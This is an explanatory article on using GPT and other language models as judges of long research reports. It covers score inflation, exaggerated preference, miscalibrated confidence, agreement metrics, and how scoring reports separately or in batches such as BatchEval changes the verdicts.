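# Overconfident GPT judges of long reports, and how scoring one report at a time or several together changes the verdict

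## What a language-model judge does, and three meanings of overconfidence

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts, usually ones written by other models. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. Two deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations, each assess Japan's elderly consumer market from 2020 to 2050. Report A estimates the size of the market under three demand scenarios and tests how much the result depends on assumptions about income and consumption. Report B divides older people into groups, such as those who live alone and may need home care, or active retirees who may spend on travel, and looks for business opportunities in each. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then judges which report is better.

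Neither is clearly better, because A is more useful for sizing the market and B for starting a delivery service. People could decide between them, but slowly. The domain experts who graded research reports for *DEER* (2025) took an hour and a half per report on average. Wu and colleagues collected 360 reports, nine for each of 40 questions, so reading each one once would take a person about 540 hours at that pace.

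### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

The judge's prompt contains the question, the report or reports, the criteria, and the scale or format for the answer. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, describe judging as a function that takes an instruction and one or more texts and returns an optional explanation and a score, preference or ranking. The instruction can also include material such as a detailed rubric or a reference report.

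Some prompts use very general criteria. The template in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and requires a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. Other prompts use criteria specific to one question. Wu and colleagues use 20 to 39 per question, such as whether an estimate of spending states the population and the assumptions behind it.

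Suppose a third system also answers the question, and its report C combines figures from web pages without reaching an estimate. Report C and all the scores below for the three reports are invented. There are three ways to present these reports to a judge.

In separate scoring, also called pointwise or single-answer grading, the judge sees one report per prompt and gives it a score. Given reports A, B and C in three separate prompts, it might score them 7, 7 and 4. The judge never sees the reports together, so whoever runs the evaluation compares the scores afterwards.

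In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two reports in one prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparing every pair takes three prompts for three reports and 36 for nine. Judges can favour a report because of its place in the prompt, which is called position bias. A common precaution is to run each pair again with the reports swapped, which doubles the number of prompts.

In batch judging, or listwise judging, the judge reads three or more reports in one prompt and scores or ranks them all.

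These definitions depend on how many reports share a prompt. The form of the output can vary within a mode. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges score both texts of a pair in one prompt, and in another condition had them only name the better text. A verdict is what someone concludes from the output about which report or system is better, and by how much.

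### Three kinds of overconfidence

People who call a GPT judge overconfident may mean one of three faults. The first is score inflation, where the judge's scores are too high. For example, it gives reports A, B and C an average of 6 points when human raters give them 5. The second is exaggerated preference, where the judge favors one system over another by too wide a margin. It might prefer system A's report to system B's on 75 of 100 questions when human raters prefer it on 55. The third is miscalibrated confidence, which is overconfidence in the strict sense. Here the judge overestimates its probability of being right, as when it is 90% certain of each of 100 choices and gets 70 of them right.

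A judge can have any of these faults without the others. Take two judges that score the three reports separately.

| Report | Human raters | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Judge 1 scores every report one point too high, but its ranking and margins match the human ones, including the tie between A and B. Judge 2 has the right average but scores A two points above B.

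A judge can be miscalibrated without making either of these errors. For example, a judge might prefer system A on 55 of 100 questions, just as people do, but not on the same 55. It picks A on 15 questions where people picked B, and B on 15 where people picked A. It favours neither system more than people do, and it agrees with them on 70 questions. It is overconfident if it reports 90% certainty on every question, but not if it reports 70%.

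A similar gap between level and ranking appears in practice. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve models, none from the GPT series, grade the same student essays. On the Portuguese essays, which are marked from 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, yet the judges' correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Either judge would have ranked the essays about equally well, but the choice between them could have decided whether a student near the pass mark passed.

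Judges can also score too low. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini both wrote and graded statistical reports about criminal sentencing, and its overall scores were slightly lower than those of human evaluators, by 0.05. It was much stricter on how the reports treated limitations in the data, giving 0.75 where the humans gave 0.94.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) contains a clear case of exaggerated preference. A language model graded feedback written by teaching assistants and feedback generated by a language model. Compared with human raters, it scored the teaching assistants' feedback lower and the generated feedback higher. These opposite errors partly cancel in an overall average, so a check for inflation alone could miss them.

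The evidence on miscalibrated confidence comes mostly from short answers. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs in which one answer was objectively correct and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4o mostly reported confidence between 90% and 100%, but it chose correctly on only 49.71% of the pairs. Research reports have no such answer key, so "correct" usually has to mean "in agreement with human raters", and disagreement among the raters affects any estimate of miscalibration.

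### Measuring agreement with people

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs that the judge decides the same way people do. People rate reports A and B equal and put both above C, while Judge 2 ranks A first, B second and C third. Judge 2 matches people on two of the three pairs but misses the tie between A and B, so its agreement is 67%.

The 67% figure depends on how ties are counted. *DEER* counts a pair as a match only if the judge and humans agree on which report is better, or agree that the two are equal. If pairs that people called a tie are dropped, Judge 2 scores 100%. Wang and colleagues also keep only pairs with a human winner, and they award half a point when the judge calls a tie.

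The choice also matters with real reports. In *CompareDR*, the full evaluation procedure, which combines separate scoring with pairwise comparison, matched 69 of 80 human preferences, or 86.25%. People called seven of the 80 pairs ties, and Wu and colleagues found that the procedure identified none of them as ties. Without those seven pairs, agreement would be 69 of 73, or about 95%.

One reason to leave ties out is that people often disagree about them. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), several annotators compared the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the cases where two annotators differed, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. But a measure that ignores ties also doesn't penalize a judge for picking a winner when the answers are tied, which is the error to catch if the concern is exaggerated preference.

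Judges often produce ties too, because a judge that scores texts separately often uses only a few whole numbers. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that GPT-4 gave both translations the same score in 47% to 70% of pairs, depending on the languages.

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Spearman's version replaces scores with ranks and computes the ordinary correlation between them. Tied reports share the average of their places, so the human ranks are 1.5 for both A and B and 3 for C. Judge 2 ranks the three reports 1, 2 and 3, which gives a correlation of 0.87 with the human ranks.

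Kendall's version works on pairs. Let C be the number of pairs that both sides order the same way, D the number they order oppositely, H the number that only the humans tie and J the number that only the judge ties. The variant known as tau-b is

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + H) × (C + D + J)).

For Judge 2 that is 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82. A tie on just one side lowers the result, but a tie on both sides earns no credit. Deutsch and colleagues show with a small example how misleading this can be. One set of scores gets one pair out of 15 wrong, while another, which has no ties, gets six wrong. Their tau-b values are almost identical, 0.78 and 0.77, but the share of correct pairs, counting ties, is 93% for the first and 60% for the second.

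No rank correlation can detect score inflation, because Judge 1's extra point doesn't change any ranks. The ordinary correlation between raw scores can't detect it either. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, points out that a judge with a constant offset can correlate highly with human scores and still be far from them. It therefore also reports the average absolute difference between the judge's scores and the human ones.

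Kappa, the third measure, corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each kept their usual mix of answers but gave them at random. Suppose people prefer system A on 90 of 100 questions. A judge that always answers "A" agrees with them 90% of the time, which is no more than chance, so its kappa is 0. Ties normally count as a third possible answer when kappa is calculated. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) treats values above 0.6 as moderate and above 0.8 as strong, while noting that opinions differ. Wu and colleagues' 86.25% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.75.

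Comparing a percentage with a kappa can mislead when they cover different pairs. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on a benchmark of chat answers and warn that 85% agreement there goes with a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to correcting for chance, but that probably explains only part of it. Their 85% excludes pairs that people rated as ties, and with two equally common answers the correction would lower 85% only to 0.70. Ties seem to account for the rest of the drop. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of pairs from the same benchmark, and with three equally common answers 66% gives a kappa of 0.49.

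These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how often human raters agree with one another on the same reports. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5's verdicts on pairs of research reports matched 68% of individual expert judgments, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. The comparison covers just ten pairs, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's figure runs from 54% to 80%, so this is too little evidence to conclude that the model matches an expert's judgment more often than a second expert would.

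### Why long reports are hard to judge

Most tests of judges use answers of a few hundred words or less. To judge a report, the model must also assess how the whole is organised and whether its sections are consistent. If report A assumes rising spending per person in its forecast and flat spending in its recommendations, each passage may read well, and the fault appears only when the two are compared. The criteria are also numerous and often vague. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) had human experts and a judge each rank three reports per question. Their rankings matched exactly in 61.11% of cases, compared with about 17% expected from random ordering, but the judge still differed from the experts on more than a third of the questions.

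Broad coverage can mislead a judge, because a long text can touch on every topic without answering the question. Chen and colleagues describe a user who asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly on software syntax and other general matters, with only a few sentences on orientation. The judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In a second case, the same judge confused two Anthropic technologies and gave 8.85 to an answer about the wrong one, while the human score was 5.37. Chen and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases show how scores can become inflated but not how often this happens.

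Accuracy does not always fall as texts get longer. When Chen and colleagues sorted texts by length, accuracy generally fell with length in three of their six datasets, including one of research reports. In a second set of research reports, accuracy was highest for texts of moderate length, and for creative writing it did not fall with length.

The judge cannot check some facts from the page. It can see that report A cites a source for its forecast, but not whether the source contains the figure. This is consistent with the comparisons by Wu and colleagues, where agreement with people was lowest on evidence, at 58.75%, and highest on reasoning, at 78.75%. In their procedure, a second model opens the cited links and searches further for claims that could affect the result. Using those findings to revise the scores left overall agreement unchanged, at 69 of 80. Fact-checking may still have made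 some verdicts more accurate, since catching an error raises agreement with human preferences only when the human raters noticed the same error.

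## Scoring each report separately

Scoring the 360 reports that Wu and colleagues collected separately takes 360 prompts, while comparing every pair of answers to the same question takes 1,440. Adding a report later takes one more prompt and doesn't change the other scores.

Evaluators usually fix the criteria, choose a scale, ask the model for reasons before the score, and average the scores from repeated calls. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Even a careful evaluator can end up with scores that are too high, or too close together to separate similar reports.

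### Fixing the criteria

The criteria and the meaning of each score go into a rubric, which should stay the same for every report. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of grading with a rubric:

- **Single rubric:** one prompt holds the whole rubric, the question and the text, and the judge returns one score.
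- **Metaprompting:** a language model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the judge checks one item per call and scores it 0 or 1, and the evaluator adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a software tool called DSPy tries many versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the smallest error on artificial practice examples.

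The texts were school essays, long answers about biology techniques, logs of AI agents ordering DNA from a supplier, and responses to harmful requests. Experts had already graded all of them. The table gives the error of GPT-4.1, the strongest judge overall, as the average distance from the expert score, divided by the range of the scale. The essay scale runs from 1 to 6, so an error of 0.134 is about two thirds of a point.

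| Method | Essays | Biology answers | Agent logs | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| List of items | – | 0.144 | 0.086 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | – | – | 0.235 |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

The single rubric has the lowest error in three columns and nearly ties for the lowest in the fourth. Some of its leads are too small to mean much, such as 0.120 against 0.122 on the biology answers. It is safer to conclude that the more elaborate methods rarely helped GPT-4.1 and sometimes made its error much worse. Dev and colleagues also report that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that is relative to weaker judges, not to the other four methods.

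Smaller models were an exception. On the biology answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 with the single rubric to 0.155 when it checked items one at a time. The biology rubrics had up to 22 items per question, which is closer to the 20 to 39 criteria that Wu and colleagues use than a general essay rubric is. Someone with a long checklist and a small judge model might therefore try checking items one at a time. None of the five judges was a reasoning model, so the ranking of methods could differ for newer models.

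The layout of the rubric seems to matter less, at least for a strong judge. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) reordered the descriptions of the scores and replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. On one set of answers, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores stayed between 0.56 and 0.60 throughout. But for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the correlation with GPT-4.1's scores on a set of chat answers fell from 0.66 to 0.51 when the descriptions came in random order.

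### Choosing the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o, score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only when both sides give identical scores, so inflated scores lower it.

Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The order was the same for GPT-4o on its own, at 0.816, 0.810 and 0.760. This counts against the ten-point scale, which Zheng and colleagues' template and many later prompts use.

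But the 150 items include tasks very different from grading reports, such as rating how similar two sentences are. On the 25 chat answers, probably the closest match, the 0–10 scale did best, at 0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5. On 25 summaries, the 0–5 scale was ahead again, by 0.582 to 0.463. With so few items of each kind, the case for preferring 0–5 when grading reports is weak.

The case for never mixing scales is stronger. GPT-4o scored chat answers on the three scales, and after conversion to a common range, the scores agreed with one another at only 0.82. If one batch of reports is scored out of 5 and another out of 10, doubling the first batch's scores does not make the two sets comparable.

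### Reasons first, then repeats

Asking for reasons first is meant to make the judge work through the text before it gives a score. It is less clear that this improves the score. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, had ChatGPT grade 1,200 news summaries from 1 to 5 in two ways. In one, it wrote a one-sentence reason and then a score. In the other, it picked one of five ready-made descriptions, each tied to a score.

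When ChatGPT wrote a reason for its score, its scores correlated better with human scores for relevance and factual consistency, but worse for coherence and fluency. Writing reasons also made it much harsher. Its average fluency score was 2.59 with reasons and 3.66 with ready-made descriptions, while people gave 4.61. ChatGPT sometimes marked a summary down for fluency because details were missing, which may explain the low average. For one system, 42% of the consistency gradings contained reasons unrelated to consistency. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake.

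Written reasons may not make a score more accurate, but a person can read a sample of them to check whether the judge applied the right criterion.

Scoring the same report several times shows how stable the score is. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges rate a better and a worse answer to each of 5,000 prompts, ten times per answer. The judges were all open-weight models, and none was a GPT model. The most stable judges gave an answer their own most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable did so only 40% to 50% of the time. A single rating is therefore a poor basis for separating two reports that are a point apart.

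Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and setting it to zero removes most of this variation. But then the evaluator can't see that the judge was about equally likely to give a 7 or an 8. Dev and colleagues note that many reasoning models do not offer that setting.

Scoring a short text repeatedly is cheap. In the RAND study, GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in about ten seconds for $0.19, so ten rounds would cost about $2. Each of three people without writing expertise took about five hours to grade the same number of essays, at a cost of $300. Their scores were on average slightly further from the experts' than GPT-4.1's. Long reports cost more per call, but grading them with a model is still much cheaper than paying people to do it.

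### Why so many reports tie

A judge that scores in whole numbers can give the same score to two reports of different quality. If the reports deserve 7.4 and 7.1 out of 10, rounding alone gives both a 7. A judge that is 0.6 points too generous would place them at 8.0 and 7.7, and give both an 8. Inflation makes ties more common by pushing reports towards the top of the scale, because scores can't go above 10. Reports that deserve 9.4 and 9.9 would round to 9 and 10, but the generous judge gives both a 10.

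Scores bunched together in an experiment by Girrbach and colleagues. The better answers often averaged above 8 out of 10, but two of the strongest judges also gave the rejected answers averages between 7 and 8. The researchers attribute this to most answers looking good when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

The share of ties is the difference between two reported figures, how often a judge scored the preferred answer at least as high as the other and how often it scored it strictly higher. On a five-point scale, the twelve judges gave tied scores to between 42.5% and 69% of pairs. On a ten-point scale, every judge tied less often, and the range was 23% to 48%.

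But a finer scale does not always add information. With ten points instead of five, Llama 3 70B separated about 15 more pairs in every 100. It put the answer preferred by GPT-4 (not by people) first in 11 of them and the rejected one first in 4. InternLM2.5 20B separated 35 more pairs in every 100, but got 17 right and 18 wrong, which is about what chance would give.

Some ways of reporting accuracy hide ties. Suppose a judge orders 40% of pairs correctly, gets 10% wrong and ties the other 50%. If the evaluator breaks the ties at random, about half of them come out right by luck and the judge appears to be 65% accurate.

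Averaging repeated scores can recover some of the lost differences. Suppose the judge gives the 7.4 report an 8 in all ten runs, and gives the 7.1 report an 8 in seven runs and a 7 in three. The averages are 8.0 and 7.7, which restores the original gap of 0.3. But ten runs are barely enough, because the second average has a standard error of about 0.14. Repeated scoring also can't separate the reports if the judge gives both an 8 every time.

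Girrbach and colleagues propose reading the score from the model's internal information instead. Just before a model writes a score, it has a probability for each number it could write. The evaluator can use these as weights:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10).

If the model assigns a 70% probability to 8 and 30% to 7, the score is the weighted average, 7.7. This takes one call and has no sampling noise. The researchers also tested two alternatives. One was to ask the judge whether the answer is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. The other was to train a probe, a small model that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations.

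The weighted scores and the "yes" probabilities were up to five percentage points more accurate on average at picking the better of two answers than ordinary ten-point scores with ties broken at random. The weighted scores matched individual ratings about as well as ordinary scores did, with correlations near 0.6 for the stronger judges. The "yes" probabilities matched them less well because most were close to 0 or 1. Probes helped where a model's probabilities were unreliable.

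This remedy has practical limits. Probes require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on GPT judges available only through OpenAI's service, and the weighted score requires a service that returns probabilities. In this set-up the model also has to give its score straight away, so there are no written reasons to check, and the finer scores can still be too high.

### Scores above the human level

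A comparison in radiology shows score inflation. In *PeFoMed*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a model that writes chest X-ray reports and tested it on 100 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of X-rays with the original hospital reports. GPT-4 and ten people (four clinical staff and six medical students) rated how closely each generated report matched the original, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

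| Score | Share of human ratings | Share of GPT-4 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 17.1% |
| 3 | 29.1% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 17.3% | 48.7% |
| Mean score | 2.24 | 3.08 |

Liu and colleagues describe the human raters as more neutral, with about 75% of their ratings at 2 or 3. In the paper's own figures, that share is 51%, and another 31% of the ratings are 0 or 1. The human raters avoided the top score, but they also found poor matches about three times as often as GPT-4 did.

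Repeating the calls would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4's mean had a standard deviation of only 0.03 over ten runs, compared with 0.42 among the ten people. Scores for individual reports probably varied more, since random errors largely cancel in an average of 100 scores. Averaging removes only random error, so more runs would have made the estimate of 3.08 more precise without bringing it closer to 2.24.

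This task is easier to define than judging a research report, because the judge has a reference text to compare with. Earlier studies found inflation without such a reference. In 2023, Shen and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with people's on summaries from twelve systems. GPT-4 was more generous than people on coherence, averaging 4.35 out of 5 against their 3.35, but harsher on fluency, with 4.29 against 4.61. It also gave one system full marks for factual consistency on all 100 of its summaries. This is one of the best-known examples of inflation, but the human average for those summaries was 4.96, so there was hardly any.

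*Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found a larger gap between GPT-4's and people's ratings when both scored critiques of other models' answers from 1 to 7. GPT-4 gave critiques by Alpaca, a small early chat model, an average of 4.7, while people gave them 2.91. Scores of 4 and above were for critiques that correctly judged whether the answer was right, so only GPT-4's average put Alpaca in that range. But people saw the competing critiques side by side and GPT-4 saw them one at a time, which may explain some of the gap.

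Newer models vary in whether they inflate scores, so an evaluator has to compare a sample of the judge's scores with human ones. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open-weight models rate how relevant passages were to a search query, from 0 to 3. The models scored 45% to 67% of the passages higher than human assessors did, and only 5% to 12% lower. Among larger models, Qwen3-Max was far too generous in Chen and colleagues' two cases, while GPT-5-mini scored slightly below the human level.

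### Subtracting a constant

Inflation is harmless if the judge adds the same amount to every report's score, as Judge 1 did in the invented example. The evaluator can then measure the average excess and subtract it.

Even then, subtracting the same amount from every score leaves tied reports tied. In the radiology comparison, subtracting 0.84 from every GPT-4 score would lower the mean to the human mean of 2.24. But nearly half of the ratings would then be 3.16, and none would be 4, the score people gave in about 17% of cases.

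The more serious problem is that inflation can differ between systems. Wang and colleagues collected critiques from four models, and GPT-4's average score across the four was 1.51 points higher than the human average. The last column of the table subtracts that amount.

| Model that wrote the critiques | Human score | GPT-4 score | GPT-4 score minus 1.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 2.91 | 4.69 | 3.18 |
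| SelFee | 3.84 | 5.49 | 3.98 |
| Shepherd | 4.41 | 5.37 | 3.86 |
| ChatGPT | 4.59 | 6.25 | 4.74 |

The overall average is now right, but the adjusted scores still put SelFee ahead of Shepherd, while people rated Shepherd more than half a point higher. GPT-4 overrated SelFee by 1.65 points and Shepherd by only 0.96, so subtracting the same constant from every score can't correct their order.

In a more extreme case from the summaries, GPT-4 gave one system 4.41 for coherence where people gave 2.38, and gave another 2.99 where people gave 3.63. Subtracting the average excess of one point from both GPT-4 scores would bring the first closer to its human score but move the second further away, and the two systems would still be in the wrong order.

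A separate correction for each system could fix this, but estimating it requires human scores for some of every system's reports.

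## Judging several reports in one prompt

A judge that scores reports separately can compare each one only with the rubric, which is one reason so many decent reports get the same 7 or 8. When several reports share a prompt, the judge can also compare them with one another, but a report's score may then depend on which other reports are in the prompt and on their order.

### How BatchEval works

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *BatchEval*, developed a procedure of this kind, mainly with GPT-4 as the judge. It has five steps:

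1. Split the texts at random into batches of ten.
2. Put each batch into one prompt with a single criterion, such as coherence. The judge writes a short analysis of every text, without scores.
3. The judge then scores all ten texts in the same response and may use decimals.
4. Sort all the texts by their latest scores, cut the sorted list into ten equal groups, and build new batches with one text from each group. Every batch now runs from weak to strong.
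5. Score the new batches, and continue until each text has five scores. The final score is their average.

The table compares the results with those of separate scoring, where GPT-4 scored each text about twenty times and the scores were averaged. The middle columns give the ordinary correlation with human scores, averaged over the criteria.

| Texts | Separate scoring | BatchEval | BatchEval's relative cost |
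|---|---|---|---|
| Chat replies | 0.682 | 0.752 | 77% |
| Whole dialogues | 0.703 | 0.750 | 40% |
| Stories | 0.529 | 0.589 | 64% |
| News summaries | 0.599 | 0.682 | 75% |

On average, scoring several texts together gave a 10.5% higher correlation and cost 64% as much as scoring them separately. The 0.682 for summaries looks like an error, because the two sets of summaries behind it have correlations of 0.785 and 0.618, which average 0.70. The true gain for summaries was probably a little larger.

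The improvement looks less impressive in other results. Rank correlation, which matters more to someone who only wants to know which report is better, rose by 7.1%. The gain also varied by criterion and by judge. For chat replies, the correlation rose from 0.651 to 0.792 on how engaging a reply was, but only from 0.778 to 0.805 on overall quality. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, the correlation for whole dialogues rose from 0.696 to 0.706.

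### Why averaging over different batches helps

Correlations can't show whether scores are too high, but Yuan and colleagues also looked at the squared error, which can. They explain the benefit of averaging with an identity. Suppose a judge scores a text several times and people give it the score y. Then

(mean score − y)² = mean of (score − y)² − variance of the scores.

This is because each error is the sum of two differences, one between the score and the judge's mean and the other between that mean and y. Squaring the sum gives the square of each difference plus a cross term. The cross terms average to zero over all the scores because differences from a mean add up to zero. The average squared error is therefore the variance of the scores plus the squared error of their mean.

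Take a text that people score 3. These scores are invented.

| | Separate scoring | Batch judging |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 | 2.6, 3.4, 4.2 |
| Mean score | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Mean squared error | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| Variance | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Squared error of the mean | 1.00 | 0.16 |

The separate scores are close to one another but all about one point too high, so averaging them barely helps. The batch scores vary much more, but averaging them cancels some of their errors.

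Variation alone does not make the average more accurate. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 have a much larger variance than 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2, but their mean is still 4 and its squared error is still 1. The extra variance only offsets the larger errors of the individual scores. Batch judging improves the average only if it moves the mean closer to the human score. It did so in the experiment with chat replies, where GPT-4's individual batch scores were more accurate than its separate scores and also varied more.

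Averaging scores across rounds helps, probably because each text is grouped with different texts each time. A middling text may score too high among weak texts in one round and too low among strong ones in the next, and these errors tend to cancel. But averaging can't remove score inflation that occurs in every batch.

### Which texts should share a batch

Yuan and colleagues changed one feature of the procedure at a time and measured the correlation with human scores for chat replies.

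| Version | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BatchEval, with batches of mixed quality | 0.752 |
| Whole-number scores instead of decimals | 0.739 |
| The judge ranks the texts before scoring them | 0.734 |
| Random batches in every round | 0.731 |
| The judge analyses and scores each text in turn | 0.728 |
| Batches of similar quality | 0.671 |
| Separate scoring | 0.682 |

Most of these differences are small, but batches of similar quality did clearly worse than separate scoring. The researchers picked the best version using the same chat replies that appear in the table, which may slightly inflate its results.

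This is a concern when grading research reports, because nine strong systems answering the same question may produce reports of similar quality whatever the evaluator does. One option is to add a clearly weak report and a clearly excellent one to every prompt as fixed points of comparison. That follows from the result for mixed batches, but the experiment did not test it.

Yuan and colleagues trace the problem to what they call batch bias. It measures how far the scores in one batch, taken together, depart from the same texts' averages over all rounds:

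batch bias = |sum of scores in this batch − sum of the texts' average scores| / number of texts.

Suppose three reports score 7, 7 and 4 in one batch, and their averages over all rounds are 6, 7 and 3.5. The batch scores add up to 18 and the averages to 16.5, so the batch bias is 1.5 / 3, or 0.5 points per report. Batch bias was largest when the reports in a batch were similar in quality and smallest when their quality was mixed. Perhaps a judge that sees only good reports spreads their scores over too much of the scale, or scores them without a clear standard for a poor one.

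Batch bias compares a judge's scores only with other scores from the same judge. A judge that scores every text one point too high in every round has a batch bias of zero, so a low value is no evidence against score inflation.

The poor result for ranking first is surprising, since people often find it easier to rank things before scoring them. To find the cause, the researchers deleted the ranking from GPT-4's response and had it score the texts using only its analyses. The correlation rose to 0.751, almost the same as for the standard procedure. GPT-4 had apparently relied too much on its own ranking.

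### More even scores, but still some ties

Yuan and colleagues argue that batch judging makes a ranking more robust because it spreads scores more evenly over the scale. When many texts have nearly the same score, a small disturbance can reorder them. They tested this by deleting 5% of the words in the dialogues and replacing another 5% with synonyms. The correlation with human scores fell from 0.703 to 0.594 for separate scoring, but only from 0.750 to 0.747 for BatchEval.

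Scoring reports in batches raised the entropy of the scores from 3.02 for separate scoring to 3.10 with whole numbers and 3.15 with decimals. Entropy is highest when every score is equally common, so the batch scores were more uniform, as the paper says. The paper also describes their entropy as lower, which appears to be a mistake. The entropy of the human scores was only 2.76, so batch judging moved the spread of scores further from the human one, even as the correlation improved.

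Decimal scores do not remove all ties either. In a sample response printed in the paper, GPT-4 scores ten dialogues for coherence from 1 to 3. It uses only four different values and gives four dialogues a 3, which leaves ten of the 45 possible pairs tied. It describes the four dialogues that scored 3 in almost identical words, so readers cannot use its analyses to tell them apart.

### Moving from short texts to long reports

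BatchEval's texts were short enough for ten to fit in one prompt, but ten reports of 9,000 tokens each would take up 90,000 tokens. Even with short dialogues, accuracy generally rose with batch size and then began to fall. Yuan and colleagues settled on ten for GPT-4, but a small model, Llama 2 13B, benefited only from batches of two or three. They expected newer models to handle larger batches. That is plausible, but a model that accepts 90,000 tokens may still compare ten reports poorly, so an evaluator should start with two or three reports per prompt and check whether adding more helps.

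BatchEval's cost saving may not carry over to long reports. The judge has to reread each text in every round because the rest of the prompt has changed, whereas twenty separate scores can come from a single reading. Rereading matters little when the texts are short and the written analyses make up much of the cost. But suppose a report has 9,000 tokens, each score comes with 200 tokens of writing, and a written token costs five times as much as a token read. Twenty separate scores then cost as much as reading 29,000 tokens, and five batch scores cost as much as reading 50,000, so BatchEval would be about 70% more expensive.

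BatchEval also mixes texts that respond to different prompts, such as replies from ten unrelated conversations, whereas someone comparing research systems usually wants to put rival reports on the same question side by side. Reports on the same question are easier to compare directly, but they are also easier for the judge to confuse.

### Results from other tasks

In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried BatchEval on programming tasks with GPT-4o, again with batches of ten and five rounds. Two people scored 150 responses for each task. The table shows how well their average score correlates with the scores from three versions of the judge. The middle version, G-Eval, averages up to twenty separate scores per response.

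| Task | One separate score | G-Eval | BatchEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code into another language | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Writing code from a description | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Summarising code | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

BatchEval improved on a single score in two of the three tasks. But for writing code, where the gain was largest, G-Eval did just as well without batches. The gain there may have come from averaging repeated scores, which doesn't require batching. The two methods also use different prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of batching. Neither method helped much with code summaries, although the two human raters agreed well on them (correlation 0.74).

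The evidence on different answers to the same question is more encouraging. In their study of judgment distributions, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge six answers to each of 160 chat prompts. When it ranked all six directly, it ordered 86.8% of the pairs the way people did. The figure was 80.5% to 83.6% when it scored each answer separately, depending on how the researchers prompted the model and read its scores, and 85.6% to 87.3% when it compared two answers at a time. Comparing every pair of six answers takes 15 prompts, or 30 if each pair appears in both orders, so ranking them directly gave nearly the same accuracy with far fewer prompts.

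When GPT-4o had to write down its preference for each of the 15 pairs before ranking the answers, its accuracy fell to 83.7%. Ranking before scoring did similar harm in BatchEval. In both cases, the judge's final verdict was worse when it had to give intermediate verdicts first.

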